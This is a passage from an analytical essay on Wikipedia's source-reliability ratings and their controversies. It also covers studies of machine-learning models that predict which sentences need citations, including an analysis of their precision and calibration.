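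Critics objected that the ADL had begun counting pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents and that it used a definition of antisemitism they considered too broad. They also cited statements by its chief executive that ADL staff had criticized. An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL acted as a "pro-Israeli advocacy group" and had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. In June editors rated it generally unreliable on the conflict, including on whether pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic. They still considered it roughly reliable on antisemitism when the topic did not involve Israel or Zionism. They accepted its symbol database as evidence that a symbol exists and for simple facts about it, but not for the symbol's history.

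The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" the organization, and more than 40 Jewish groups criticized the downgrade. Part of the dispute is about how to define antisemitism, which affects which incidents the ADL should count. Checking the accuracy of its counts can't settle that question, so the rating involves more than the ADL's record of factual errors.

### Grokipedia and archive.today

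More recently, editors have had to judge websites unlike ordinary publishers, such as Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose AI model Grok writes the articles. It opened on October 27, 2025, with about 885,000 articles (Lawfare, 2026). The Chenab Times (2026) reports that by October 31 Wikipedia had filters that warned editors who tried to add links to it, or logged the attempts. Editors debated the site during October and November. Critics argued that it lacked safeguards for neutrality, transparency and openness, and worried about statements from xAI's leaders that favored particular ideological positions. Grokipedia was still unacceptable as a source in early 2026, and editors now class it as deprecated on their list of perennial sources.

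Grokipedia readers can request corrections through a form, and each article has a public log of what happened to those requests. But the AI model is supposed to review every request, so the system that wrote a disputed sentence also decides whether to change it. On Wikipedia, someone who took part in a discussion is not supposed to close it.

Archive.today, which stores copies of other sites' pages, is also listed as deprecated. Unlike a newspaper, an archive needs to be judged by whether its copies match the originals, since an altered copy is misleading even if the original was accurate. An unaltered copy of an inaccurate article can still be reliable evidence of what the newspaper published.

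### What makes a rating open to challenge

Because editors publish their reasons, a publisher can respond to them. After the 2017 decision, a spokesperson for the *Mail* told Mayhew that the paper and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, and that Britain's press regulator had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. *Press Gazette*, which published Mayhew's article, counted four upheld rulings against each over the regulator's first two years. Neither figure measures how often the stories were wrong, because a regulator's rulings don't cover errors that nobody complains about. But both are evidence from outside Wikipedia that readers can compare with the editors' examples.

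Editors can limit a rating to certain subjects or dates instead of giving a whole outlet one average score. A limited rating is easier to contest because the source has less to disprove. These limits also partly answer an objection from Will Oremus of *Slate*, quoted in *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017). Oremus praised the openness of the *Mail* decision but warned that "Bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum".

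Someone who disputes a closing statement can question its author, who has to answer. They can also file a formal appeal, according to Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard. Editors can overturn the result itself through a later request for comment, preferably one that offers new evidence or a new argument. They challenged the *Mail* decision this way and upheld it, in 2018 by some accounts and in 2019 according to the deprecated sources page. In the Fox discussion, one participant asked KevinL to forbid further mass debates for a while. KevinL refused, but urged editors to consider how much work these discussions take.

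Editors have corrected at least one procedural mistake by reopening a decision. In 2019 they agreed to deprecate a group of sources associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine. The television channel 112 Ukraine was blacklisted as a result, although nobody had discussed it specifically. An editor noticed this in 2020, and the community reversed the blacklisting. Editors still considered the channel generally unreliable but did not agree to deprecate it. The mistake was easy to find because the discussion that supposedly justified the blacklisting was public.

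The right to object has limits. Editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a recent, strong consensus as disruptive. They also restrict canvassing, or recruiting people to influence a discussion. In June 2026 the community banned Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who had campaigned against its deprecation of sources. *An exclusive club* (Bri, Smallbones and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors accused him of canvassing his 90,000 followers on X in support of a project on intellectual diversity. Without a rule against canvassing, anyone with a large following could overwhelm a debate among a hundred people. But the rule also makes it harder for readers who don't edit Wikipedia to organize against a rating they think is wrong.

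### Where the procedure is weak

Some ratings are based on very few opinions. A source can qualify for the perennial sources list after two significant discussions, and a noticeboard discussion with only two participants can count as significant if its heading names the source. Editors had discussed starsunfolded.com, a site that copies material about Indian entertainers, in 2016 and 2019 before one of them proposed deprecating it in July 2020. Another editor added it to the list about 16 hours later, after a handful of people had commented. Someone who sees only the category may give that entry as much weight as the result of the ADL debate, which had 120 participants.

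Even the larger discussions involve few people compared with Wikipedia's readership. Mayhew reports that 58 of 84 editors supported the *Mail* proposal, while the *Mail* itself counted 75 votes. The *Mail* compared its figure with Wikipedia's 30 million registered accounts, which is misleading because account holders aren't necessarily active editors. Critics allege that the participants share a political bias, and if they do, a larger turnout wouldn't help much.

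Most participants also use pseudonyms, so outsiders often can't check whether they have expertise or a conflict of interest. After the *Mail* decision, Hillbillyholiday wrote, apparently in jest, that they had used "Mail-style tactics" of sensationalism and misrepresenting sources. The remark gives the *Mail* a fair reason to want the evidence checked, though it doesn't show that the evidence was false. Pseudonyms also protect people. According to TeeVeeed and colleagues, Hillbillyholiday said that *Mail* personnel twice visited a family member uninvited. Editors who had to give their real names might be less willing to criticize a powerful newspaper.

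Editors are generally expected to assume that an old rating still holds unless something suggests that circumstances have changed, although the list marks most discussions as stale after four calendar years without a new one. The May 2024 copy lists Antiwar.com as generally unreliable, based on discussions that ended in 2011. That rating may be correct, but once editors stop citing a site, they have less reason to read it and notice an improvement, much as the scientists in Zollman's simulations stopped collecting data on a method they had abandoned.

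Earlier decisions also influence new ones. Editors usually base proposals for deprecation on the wording of the 2017 *Mail* decision. They don't accept the argument that an equally bad source is still in use, because anyone could use that argument to block any deprecation. This keeps discussions manageable, but it also lets editors treat two similar sources differently without having to explain why.

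The categories don't specify error rates, so nobody can say whether they are calibrated. A "generally reliable" newspaper might get 90% of its factual statements right, or 99%. KevinL noted in the Fox decision that Wikipedia's guideline gives very limited guidance on how reliable a source has to be, and that participants disagreed about this. Two editors could agree on which errors Fox had made and still choose different categories.

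Many people also treat the list as stricter than it is. Newspapers reported the *Mail* decision as a ban, but in The Outline's *Wikipedia's ban of the Daily Mail didn't really happen*, John Lubbock of the charity Wikimedia UK described it as a general rule to use better references when they exist. Editors have been confused too. In a November 2019 thread in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, Andy Dingley complained that editors were using the word "deprecate" without agreeing on what it meant or what they should do about a deprecated source. Another participant found the word in the second *Mail* discussion but apparently not in the first, which had supposedly created the category.

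### Proposals to shorten or divide the list

In September 2024, the editor Levivich argued on the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list that it had become a list of "approved and unapproved sources" (*Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Archive 11*). Levivich objected to entries for sources that nobody seriously disputes, such as the BBC, and to entries based on one or two small or very old discussions. Levivich proposed requiring at least three discussions within the past five or ten years, each with at least five editors commenting on the source's reliability. Levivich also wanted to restrict new requests for comment to sources that editors had repeatedly failed to agree on, or whose last request was several years old. An event such as a major scandal would justify an earlier request.

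This would have removed entries like the one for Antiwar.com. Supporters of a shorter list could say a 13-year-old opinion shouldn't guide anyone. Nikkimaria questioned the time limit because ratings would expire even if editors hadn't changed their minds. Aquillion thought a lack of recent discussion often shows that an entry is working, and that editors need to be able to flag new misinformation sites quickly. A lack of discussion doesn't show who is right on its own, since editors may agree with a rating or may have forgotten it.

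The disagreement came partly from two different uses of the list. Levivich wanted it to prevent repetitive debates, which requires entries only for sources that people keep debating. SamuelRiv wanted a list that people and software could look sources up in, which works better with more entries. SamuelRiv also warned about a separate guide for editors who review new pages. One editor had sorted its sources into three tiers, and other people had used those tiers uncritically in their scripts, which the editor had never intended.

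ActivelyDisinterested proposed splitting the list in two, with one page for ratings and another for past discussions. Masem suggested keeping the table for problematic sources and moving undisputed ones to a simple index with links. Others wanted to keep all the entries but organize them better, for example by giving each source its own page of details. Cortador feared that removing reliable sources from the list would let people who wanted to delete well-sourced material claim that those sources were no longer approved. That claim could succeed only if editors already read the list as a register of approved sources.

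Levivich dropped the stricter criteria after two days and suggested simply asking the community whether the list should change. Elli doubted that such an open question would produce a useful consensus. That October, another editor asked why such a widely cited page wasn't a formal guideline. Aaron Liu answered that it only summarizes agreements reached elsewhere. Iljhgtn, who wanted the list reformed if not abolished, said that people already used it as an excuse to remove citations on a large scale.

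An objection to a single entry can lead to a request for comment, as it did with *Bild*, a German tabloid. In December 2024, Alaexis asked why the list rated *Bild* unreliable after only three discussions with a few contributors. Hemiauchenia replied that the German Press Council had reprimanded it 26 times in 2021. Alaexis pointed out that the reasons for such reprimands included violations of privacy, which don't show whether a story is true. Hemiauchenia opened the request for comment to settle the question within a day and a half of Alaexis first asking it.

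## What studies of Wikipedia's source decisions have measured

After Wikipedia editors deprecate or blacklist a source, citations to it disappear much faster. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, using the site's editing history, which records when editors added and removed each citation. The median citation lasted 146 days in the year before a source was listed and 45 days in the year after.

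The real effect may be smaller. The researchers left the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* out of their main analysis because editors kept disputing their status, and citations to both papers tended to last a long time. They also defined a citation's lifespan as the time from its addition to its removal, so citations that nobody has removed have no lifespan to measure. Editors usually hold a formal discussion about a source when many of them already object to it, so they might have removed its citations faster even without a decision.

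The study also tracked the share of an article's citations that point to deprecated or blacklisted sites, in 20,000 randomly chosen articles and the 10,000 most viewed, through all their versions from 2010 to 2020. The average stayed below 1% for the whole decade, so there was never much to remove. It began to fall in 2018 in the random articles, the year editors started the perennial sources list. It began to fall in 2016 in the most viewed articles, so the list can't have started that decline.

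### Following the list and being accurate

These measurements show that editors follow the list, but not that articles became more accurate. If an editor replaces a link to a *Mail* story with a link to another newspaper's copy of it, the article's score improves even though the sentence is no more accurate. The score also improves if the editor deletes a true sentence along with its citation. Baigutanova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether cited sources support the sentences that cite them.

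One comparison suggests that editors learned to avoid particular sites rather than poor sources in general. The share of articles citing at least one of the 54 sites that editors had deprecated or blacklisted by September 2021 fell from 0.95% before 2018 to 0.17% by March 2022. Over the same period, the share citing any of the 791 sites on an outside list compiled by Melissa Zimdars stayed at 0.65%. Some of those citations are probably harmless, because her list covers satire and clickbait as well as false news, and an article about a satirical website may have good reason to cite it. But if editors had become more careful about sources in general, the share should still have fallen at least a little.

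A direct test of whether deprecating a source makes articles more accurate would start with statements that relied on the source before its deprecation and track what editors did with each one. People who didn't know which version came first could then check the old and new versions against records the editors hadn't used. The test would also need to include a similar source that editors never deprecated, since articles may improve over time anyway.

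### Who stayed to make the decisions

*Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023) comes closer to measuring accuracy because it examines what articles state rather than what they cite. Steinsson followed the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism from 2001 to 2020. He sorted each version into one of five categories, ranging from presenting a fringe view without criticism to rejecting it in Wikipedia's own voice. No article moved toward endorsing the fringe view. The article on homeopathy, for example, at first reported what advocates and critics said, but the 2020 version called homeopathy pseudoscientific in its first line.

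That change made the homeopathy article more accurate. But Steinsson found that the shift was well under way before editors deprecated any sources, so rating news sources may not have caused the improvement. He attributes the shift to who won the early arguments and who then left.

The arguments were about Wikipedia's neutrality rule, which tells editors to represent significant views from reliable sources fairly and in proportion. Some editors took this to mean reporting both sides of a dispute, while others thought it required stating the scientific consensus as fact. Steinsson calls the first camp "pro-fringe" and the second "anti-fringe". In 2005 and 2006 the Arbitration Committee, a small body of elected editors, ruled on disputes over climate change and pseudoscience and sanctioned mainly pro-fringe editors. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors, many of them anti-fringe, helped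 write guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources.

Each defeat made the pro-fringe editors' next defeat more likely. With fewer allies, a pro-fringe editor had to reverse more edits personally, which broke the rules against edit-warring and could lead to a ban. Other pro-fringe editors gave up or adapted to the new interpretation of the rules. Newcomers mostly learned that interpretation from the editors who remained. Baigutanova and colleagues found some evidence of such learning. On randomly chosen articles, newcomers who had once edited alongside an experienced editor were later less likely to add risky sources than similar newcomers who hadn't. The difference was negligible on the most viewed articles.

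Steinsson argues that editors could deprecate the *Daily Mail* in 2017 because many of the people who had blocked earlier attempts to ban sources were gone. He reports that a proposal usually needs about two-thirds support, and by Mayhew's count 58 of 84 editors (69%) supported this one. Four more opponents would have reduced support to 66%. There is no exact cutoff, but a few departures could have affected the outcome, so his argument is plausible. In the four years after the *Mail* decision, editors deprecated 38 more sources.

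A source's rating can then determine what an article states. Steinsson gives the example of *The New York Times* calling something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagreeing. Editors would once have attributed each view to its newspaper. After they rated the *Post* unreliable, they could leave out its objection and state the *Times*'s description as fact.

Steinsson rejects the "fake news" sites of 2016 as an alternative explanation because the change began years earlier. He also rejects an influx of new editors, because newcomers had to adapt to the existing editors or leave. He also finds that editors who stayed mostly kept voting as they always had.

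Steinsson counts conservatism as part of the pro-fringe outlook and liberalism as part of the anti-fringe one, as The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023) points out. This makes it hard to tell whether editors left after losing arguments about homeopathy or about politics. He also didn't release the data on which editors he put in which camp, so others can't easily check his classifications.

A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's article *Ideological bias on Wikipedia* summarizes other research in which editors' slant declined with experience, fastest among those who worked on the most slanted articles. That research also estimated that Republican material took about a year longer than Democratic material to reach a neutral point of view. These findings are compatible with Steinsson's, because the editors who stay can become more moderate while more people leave from one side than the other.

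The departures may well have improved Wikipedia's judgment of medical sources, since people who believe in homeopathy are poor judges of them. But the same process could entrench a mistake. Steinsson notes that the Croatian Wikipedia had the same core rules but came to lend credence to pseudohistory, and The Signpost observes that the process he describes can favor any side. When the losers of one debate don't take part in the next, a strong consensus is weaker evidence that the decision is right, and fewer people remain who would notice an error against their side and ask to reopen the question.

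### The charge of political bias

Conservative critics say this has already happened with the news media. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a project of the conservative Media Research Center, compared the perennial sources list with a chart of outlets' political bias from the company AllSides. It concluded that Wikipedia had "effectively blacklisted" 100% of right-leaning outlets, while editors rated 84% of left-leaning ones generally reliable. It regards the list as a main cause of bias in Wikipedia's articles. It also argued that the excluded outlets were more likely to treat the Republican majority in Congress and the incoming Trump administration fairly.

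The 100% figure seems to come from counting every outlet below the top category as blacklisted. The *Washington Examiner*, which reported on the study, noted that Wikipedia's editors had reached "no consensus" about the *Examiner*. That rating still permits some uses, so it isn't a blacklisting. Still, by the MRC's count, no right-leaning outlet on the chart had the top rating.

The journalist Ashley Rindsberg makes a more detailed case in *How Wikipedia Launders Regime Propaganda*. He finds only two conservative American outlets rated generally reliable, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Weekly Standard*, and adds that the *Journal*'s news pages lean further left than its opinion page. He objects that editors rate the right-leaning *New York Post* unreliable but the left-leaning *New York Daily News* reliable. He also objects that China's state-owned Xinhua and *China Daily* get a middle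 rating and that Qatar-owned Al Jazeera gets the top one. Editors may have given Xinhua a middle rating because it can be good evidence of the Chinese government's position even when it is poor evidence of the facts. But a reader who sees only the category won't know that, and will reasonably conclude that editors trust Xinhua more than the *Post*.

Larry Sanger argues in *Abolish source blacklists*, one of nine theses he published in 2025, that Wikipedia should explicitly permit citations to the sources it now excludes, because they can contain valid and important information. He calls Wikipedia's source blacklist "ideologically one-sided" and says editors treat it as strict policy though it has never officially been one. Under his proposal, editors would judge individual claims more and whole sources less, which would bring back many of the arguments they created the list to avoid.

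Sanger also drafted the original neutrality rule, and Steinsson reports that he has condemned how later editors interpret it. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Cofounder Larry Sanger Banned From Site for 'Canvassing'*, Sanger said his June 2026 ban proved that the site suppresses ideological diversity, while editors said he had ignored an earlier warning about canvassing. Even if the ban was justified, it removed a prominent opponent of the current rules from future discussions.

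The dispute reached Congress in August 2025, when James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, and Nancy Mace, chair of its cybersecurity subcommittee, wrote to the head of the Wikimedia Foundation as part of an investigation into Wikipedia. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus 'Bias' Complaints* (2025) argued that Congress has no constitutional authority to investigate a private website's editorial decisions, and accused Comer and Mace of trying to expose editors' identities. In June 2026, Twin Cities News Talk's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026) still listed the committee among those investigating alleged bias and manipulation. An investigation could produce useful evidence about how editors reach decisions. But if it also identified the editors, some would probably stop taking part, which would change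 who decides without showing whether any rating is wrong.

Defenders of the list reply that the outlets differ in accuracy as well as politics. The Wikipedian's *The Right's War on Wikipedia* (2025) accuses the MRC of "false equivalence". *Who Gets to Define What's "Reliable" on Wikipedia?*, by the consultancy Beutler Ink, says editors restricted Breitbart News for spreading falsehoods, publishing personal information about Wikipedia editors, and repeated spamming. Of these reasons, only the first bears directly on whether Breitbart's stories are true. Beutler Ink also notes that editors rate the conservative-leaning *Times* of London generally reliable. This counts against the idea that editors are prejudiced against all conservative newspapers, but the critics mostly have American ones in mind.

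The best data on the politics of Wikipedia's news sources come from *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia*, by Yang and Colavizza. They scored each outlet by the politics of its Facebook followers, from −2 for an entirely "very liberal" audience to 2 for an entirely "very conservative" one. They could score about 4.9 million of the 29.3 million citations in English Wikipedia in May 2020. Their average score was −0.51, about halfway between an audience of moderates and an audience of liberals. The average hardly varied across broad subjects such as culture, geography and science.

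An average of −0.51 shows bias only if a fair selection of sources would average zero. Bayer (2023), in *Wikipedia's "moderate yet systematic" liberal citation bias*, explains that every study of this kind must choose a neutral baseline, and that earlier researchers used the language of the US Congress, a questionable standard for an international encyclopedia. The Facebook scores have a similar problem. If most outlets that do original reporting have liberal audiences, a random selection of them would also average below zero. The data also come from a single date, so they can't show whether deprecating sources changed the average.

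Yang and Colavizza did test whether editors lean liberal because they prefer reliable outlets, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. If that were the whole explanation, the most reliable outlets they cite should also be the most liberal. The pattern was less tidy:

| Reliability rating | Leaning compared with "mostly factual" outlets |
|---|---|
| Very high | 0.16 points more conservative |
| High | 0.09 points more liberal |
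| Mixed | 0.20 points more liberal |
| Low | 0.09 points more conservative |
| Very low | 0.07 points more conservative |

These differences are small, and the full model, which also included articles' topics, explained less than 5% of the variation in leaning. *The Guardian* may also affect them a good deal, because Media Bias/Fact Check rated it "mixed" and it received more than half of the citations in the most liberal group. As Bayer notes, Wikipedia's editors consider Media Bias/Fact Check generally unreliable because it is self-published.

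So the critics are right that the news Wikipedia cites leans liberal and that American conservative outlets seldom get the top rating. Whether the ratings are unfair depends on how editors treat conservative and liberal outlets that make the same number of errors. The MRC's percentages don't measure that, and neither do Yang and Colavizza's averages, which cover only the outlets that editors chose to cite.

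### Sources that one language rejects and another uses

The English list applies only to English Wikipedia, and other editions make their own decisions. In *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) examined 5.2 million articles from 314 editions that cited at least one source on the English list. Six years after English editors deprecated the *Daily Mail*, 181 editions still cited it. The Russian news site lenta.ru, which English editors had blacklisted, was commonly cited in the Russian and Armenian editions. Chinese articles often cited huanqiu.com, a Chinese Communist Party tabloid that English editors reject.

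These editions have considered the English decision and disagreed with it in only a minority of cases. Only 12 editions had their own list in May 2023, and editors kept only six of those up to date. The researchers could compare four in detail.

| Edition | Articles citing a site on the English list | Articles citing a site on the edition's own list | Sites on its own list | Share of those also on the English list |
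|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 2.4% | 0.8% | 51 | 54.9% |
| Russian | 11.6% | 5.7% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 11.5% | 10.0% | 211 | 17.5% |
| English | 22.9% | 22.9% | 1,156 | 100% |

Russian editors had listed just nine of the sites on the English list. A missing entry may mean they trust the site or that nobody has raised it for discussion.

Bad citations also seem to spread through translation. For each source, the researchers compared the English articles that cite it with the articles that cite it in another language, and measured how much their subjects overlap. If ten articles cite a site in each language and five subjects appear in both sets, there are 15 subjects in total and the score is 5 out of 15, or one-third. Deprecated and blacklisted sources scored higher on average than reliable ones. A popular newspaper may score low because editors in each language find different stories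 in it, while a citation to an obscure bad site is more likely to be copied when an article is translated.

The risk is greatest in smaller editions. Among Uzbek articles that cite a deprecated or blacklisted site, 73% began as translations, as did 58% of the Hebrew ones. The figure was below 5% in large editions such as the Russian, German and Japanese. The study used only the latest version of each article, so it can't show which language had a citation first. But translation does make mistakes harder to correct, because when an editor removes a bad source from the English article, the citation stays in the Uzbek translation until somebody there notices.

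Baigutanova and colleagues suggest that the editions could develop a shared list. This would help editions with too few volunteers to investigate hundreds of websites, but it would also spread any mistake in the English ratings to every language. English-speaking editors would also struggle to judge a local paper they can't read. The researchers therefore want smaller editions to join the discussions, particularly about sources published only in their own language.

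### Communities with few published sources

Some knowledge has no source to rate because nobody has published it. Suppose the elders of a village can explain how families there have shared water for generations, but no book or newspaper has described the arrangement. An editor who interviews them can't use their answers in an article, because Wikipedia prohibits original research and requires a published source. Abolishing the perennial sources list wouldn't change this, because no outlet has published the information.

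Yang and Colavizza warn briefly that Wikipedia's sourcing rules can keep out broad areas of knowledge, especially from cultures that pass it on orally, and they think more diverse sources might reduce bias. Their figures concern the politics of news audiences and don't measure how much knowledge the rules exclude.

Research on academic citations gives firmer evidence of a related bias. Zheng and colleagues found that Wikipedia cited publications by women less often than expected, according to Yang and Colavizza, and that its citations favored authors at institutions in English-speaking countries, according to Baigutanova and colleagues. The less-cited authors had already published, so a shortage of publications can't fully explain the gap. Editors may search mainly in English or start from papers that are already well known.

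The two problems need different remedies. Editors can correct a bias among published authors by searching more widely under the existing rules. For the village, somebody must first create a source, for example by recording interviews with the elders and putting them in a public archive. Readers could then check whether an article reports the elders correctly, but they would still have to decide how much to trust what the elders said.

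## Models that predict which sentences need a citation

Someone has to decide that a sentence needs a source before anyone can argue about whether the source is good enough. Wikipedia's verifiability rule requires a source for any statement that people have challenged or are likely to challenge. An editor should cite a source for the claim that an internet provider had three outages last year, but nobody will ask for one for the claim that people use the internet to send email, because that is common knowledge. Readers have to take common knowledge on trust, so a false belief that most editors share can stay in an article for years because nobody thinks to ask for evidence.

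AI search tools make the same decision when they link to a source after one sentence but not the next. A user who sees no link can't tell whether the statement is too obvious to need a source or the tool has no source for it.

### Learning from Wikipedia's best articles

In *Citation Needed*, Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) developed a citation-need model, a program that predicts whether a sentence should carry a citation. They first had to find out why editors cite. Editors who tag a sentence "citation needed" can type a reason, but many of the 200,000 entries they collected were about something else, such as a broken link. So they condensed guidance from the English, French and Italian editions of Wikipedia into 28 rules, and asked 36 editors to explain their choices on real sentences.

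The result was a list of 13 reasons. Eight are reasons to cite: the sentence contains a quotation, statistics, a surprising or controversial claim, somebody's opinion, a detail of somebody's private life, a scientific claim, a historical fact that isn't common knowledge, or something else that needs support. The other five are reasons not to. The sentence may be common knowledge, describe the plot of the book or film that the article is about, summarize in the opening section something the article supports later, repeat a claim that is cited elsewhere, or need no citation for some other reason. Summaries and repeated claims have sources elsewhere, so a missing citation doesn't always mean missing evidence. This is a problem for every model in this section.

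Redi and colleagues trained their model on sentences from featured articles, which editors have voted Wikipedia's best. They used 10,000 sentences with a citation as examples that need one, and 10,000 without as examples that don't. The uncited examples came only from paragraphs with no citations, which excluded sentences that a citation elsewhere in the paragraph might cover.

The model scored 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises when a model flags more of the sentences that need a citation and fewer of those that don't. Individual editors who judged sentences from featured articles, with the citations hidden, scored 0.77. They recognized nearly all of the cited sentences but also wanted citations for many that had none. Redi and colleagues suggest that when people quickly judge an unfamiliar article, they fall back on the general rule that anything open to challenge needs a source.

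However, this test counts an answer as right only if it matches the featured article. An editor who asks for a citation that the article lacks is marked wrong, even if the sentence needs one. The result shows that the model predicts the community's habits better than a single editor does, not that it has better judgment. Some of those habits concern layout. In featured articles, the best single predictor was whether the sentence was in the opening section, where editors often leave citations out.

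A second model, trained on about 4,000 sentences that paid online workers had labeled, predicted why a sentence needs a citation. It did moderately well on historical facts (an F1 of 0.61) and scientific claims (0.59), and badly on opinions (0.15), private life (0.09) and controversial claims (0.04). It had few training examples for some of these categories, and it could still flag a controversial sentence as needing a citation without identifying the reason. But editors couldn't have used it to find the most contentious claims and check those first.

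The citation-need model also failed outside Wikipedia. In a test on statements from British and American political debates, it marked most as needing no check. Spoken claims are very different from encyclopedia sentences, so a company couldn't safely use such a model in a chatbot without retraining it on text like the chatbot's own.

### The Reference Need system

By September 2025, more than 550,000 articles on English Wikipedia had at least one "citation needed" tag, and people were editing the site about six times a second. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Trokhymovych and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Wikimedia Foundation now runs to estimate how much of an article lacks citations.

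The researchers again started from featured articles. They labeled a sentence as needing a citation only if it had one, then removed the citation markers. They trained the model on 100,000 sentences, 20,000 each from the English, French, German, Spanish and Russian editions, with equal numbers of cited and uncited sentences. The model is a compressed version of multilingual BERT, a language model that is older and much smaller than the ones behind today's chatbots. It receives the sentence, the sentences before and after it, the section's title and the language.

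They then tested the model on 30,000 sentences from other articles in ten languages, including five it had not been trained on. Of those five, it did about as well in Portuguese, Persian and Italian as in the training languages, but worse in Chinese and Japanese.

To score an article, the system accepts the cited sentences as they are and runs the model on the uncited ones. The score is the number of flagged sentences divided by the number of cited plus flagged sentences:

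score = flagged ÷ (cited + flagged)

If an article has 30 cited sentences and the model flags 14 of the others, the score is 14/44, or 0.318, so the system estimates that about a third of the sentences that need a citation don't have one.

The formula treats all citations equally, so a sentence that cites a deprecated tabloid counts the same as one that cites a regulator's measurements. An editor could lower the score from 0.318 to 0.259 by adding citations to ten sentences the model hadn't flagged, while leaving the 14 it had flagged uncited. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikipedia's data to companies, includes the score in its service, along with a separate Reference Risk score that concerns the sources themselves. A search company could use either score to decide how far to trust an article.

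The deployed version has an AUC of 0.750, which means it scores a random cited sentence above a random uncited one 75% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Its precision is 0.655, so about two-thirds of the sentences it flagged in the test had a citation. Its recall is 0.743, so it found about three-quarters of the cited sentences. A larger model reached an AUC of 0.777 but took more than four times as long per sentence, and the Foundation runs these models on ordinary processors with a target of half a second per request.

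These figures are lower than the 0.90 that Redi and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. On the English part of the new test, the 2019 model's F1 was only 0.49, and it found just 40% of the cited sentences. The most likely reason is that many of the new test's uncited sentences come from paragraphs that contain citations. Those sentences resemble the cited sentences around them, and the same citations often cover them too.

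Baigutanova and colleagues also asked larger language models whether each sentence needed a reference. The best, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had an AUC of 0.619, and Mistral 7B had 0.557. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers gave them no examples or extra training. The researchers chose models the Foundation might realistically be able to run, so the comparison supports the Foundation's choice of a small trained model, but it is weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do.

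### What a flag is worth

The precision of 0.655 depends on the share of test sentences that had citations, which was half. Given that share, the published figures imply that the model flagged 74.3% of the cited sentences and 39.1% of the uncited ones. A flag is therefore only about 1.9 times as likely for a cited sentence as for an uncited one, a weaker likelihood ratio than the trade magazine's 3 in the earlier outage example.

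In German featured articles, only about 23% of sentences have a citation. Suppose the error rates stay the same and the model is run on 1,000 such sentences with the citations hidden. It would flag 171 of the 230 cited sentences and 301 of the 770 uncited ones. Only 171 of its 472 flags would be right, so its precision would fall to about 0.36. Its probabilities would also be too high, because half the sentences it was trained on had citations. When it rates one of these German sentences 66% likely to need a citation, the actual chance would be about 36%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal this calibration failure.

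In practice the system examines only uncited sentences, so the reliability of its flags depends on how many of those really need a source. The article in the earlier example, with a score of 0.318, could be a featured article with 30 cited sentences and 36 uncited ones. None of the 36 needs a citation by the standard the researchers used for training, but the model would still flag about 14 of them, making an exemplary article appear to lack about a third of its citations. A German featured article with 23 cited sentences and 77 uncited ones would score about 0.57.

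The flags are more useful on a bad article. Suppose one has 10 cited sentences and 50 uncited ones, 35 of which need a source. The model would flag about 32, 26 of them correctly, and the score would be 0.76, close to the true figure of 0.78. So the score can help someone find the worst articles within one language. It is much less reliable for estimating how many citations a good article lacks or for comparing a German article with an English one.

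Developers could correct part of this by adjusting the model's probabilities to the share of sentences that editors cite in each edition. But nobody has an independent record of how many sentences need a citation, so that share shows only what editors currently do.

### Whose habits become the standard

Baigutanova and colleagues read some of the articles and found that German editors often list books at the end without linking them to particular sentences, so they don't necessarily give less evidence. A model that counts each unlinked sentence as needing no citation learns this German footnote convention rather than which claims need support.

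Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, used a different rule. They counted a sentence as needing a citation if any sentence in its paragraph had one. They also left out articles' opening sections. For three languages in which both teams used only featured articles, the two rules give very different answers:

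| Language | Sentences needing a citation, by Baigutanova and colleagues' rule | By Quaremba and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 98% |
| Russian | 39% | 96% |
| German | 23% | 69% |

Neither rule is clearly right. Quaremba and colleagues point to the German article on the city of Augsburg, where a section on its waters has six paragraphs and a single citation at the end of the last one. That citation appears to support all six, but their rule counts the first five as needing no citation. They also checked 540 labels by hand and found at least 90% correct in every language, but they were checking whether they had applied the rule correctly, not whether the rule picks out the sentences that need evidence.

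They collected about five million sentences in 18 languages, including Albanian, Armenian, Macedonian and Uzbek, and trained separate models for each language on 5,000 of them. Small models trained this way averaged about 71% accuracy on tests where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between languages. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 reached 90% in English but 61% in Armenian and 54% in Bulgarian.

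The same study tested two newer commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though both are now out of date. Even with a few examples in the prompt, they averaged only 62% and 63%, partly because they flagged more sentences as needing a citation than Wikipedia's editors do. Quaremba and colleagues' scores for GPT-5.2 on German, without examples, imply that it flagged about 97% of the sentences that counted as needing a citation and 88% of those that didn't. The editors in the 2019 study also tended to ask for too many citations. A model that applies the verifiability rule literally will do badly on a test of what editors actually do, and in the Augsburg article it might be right and the label wrong.

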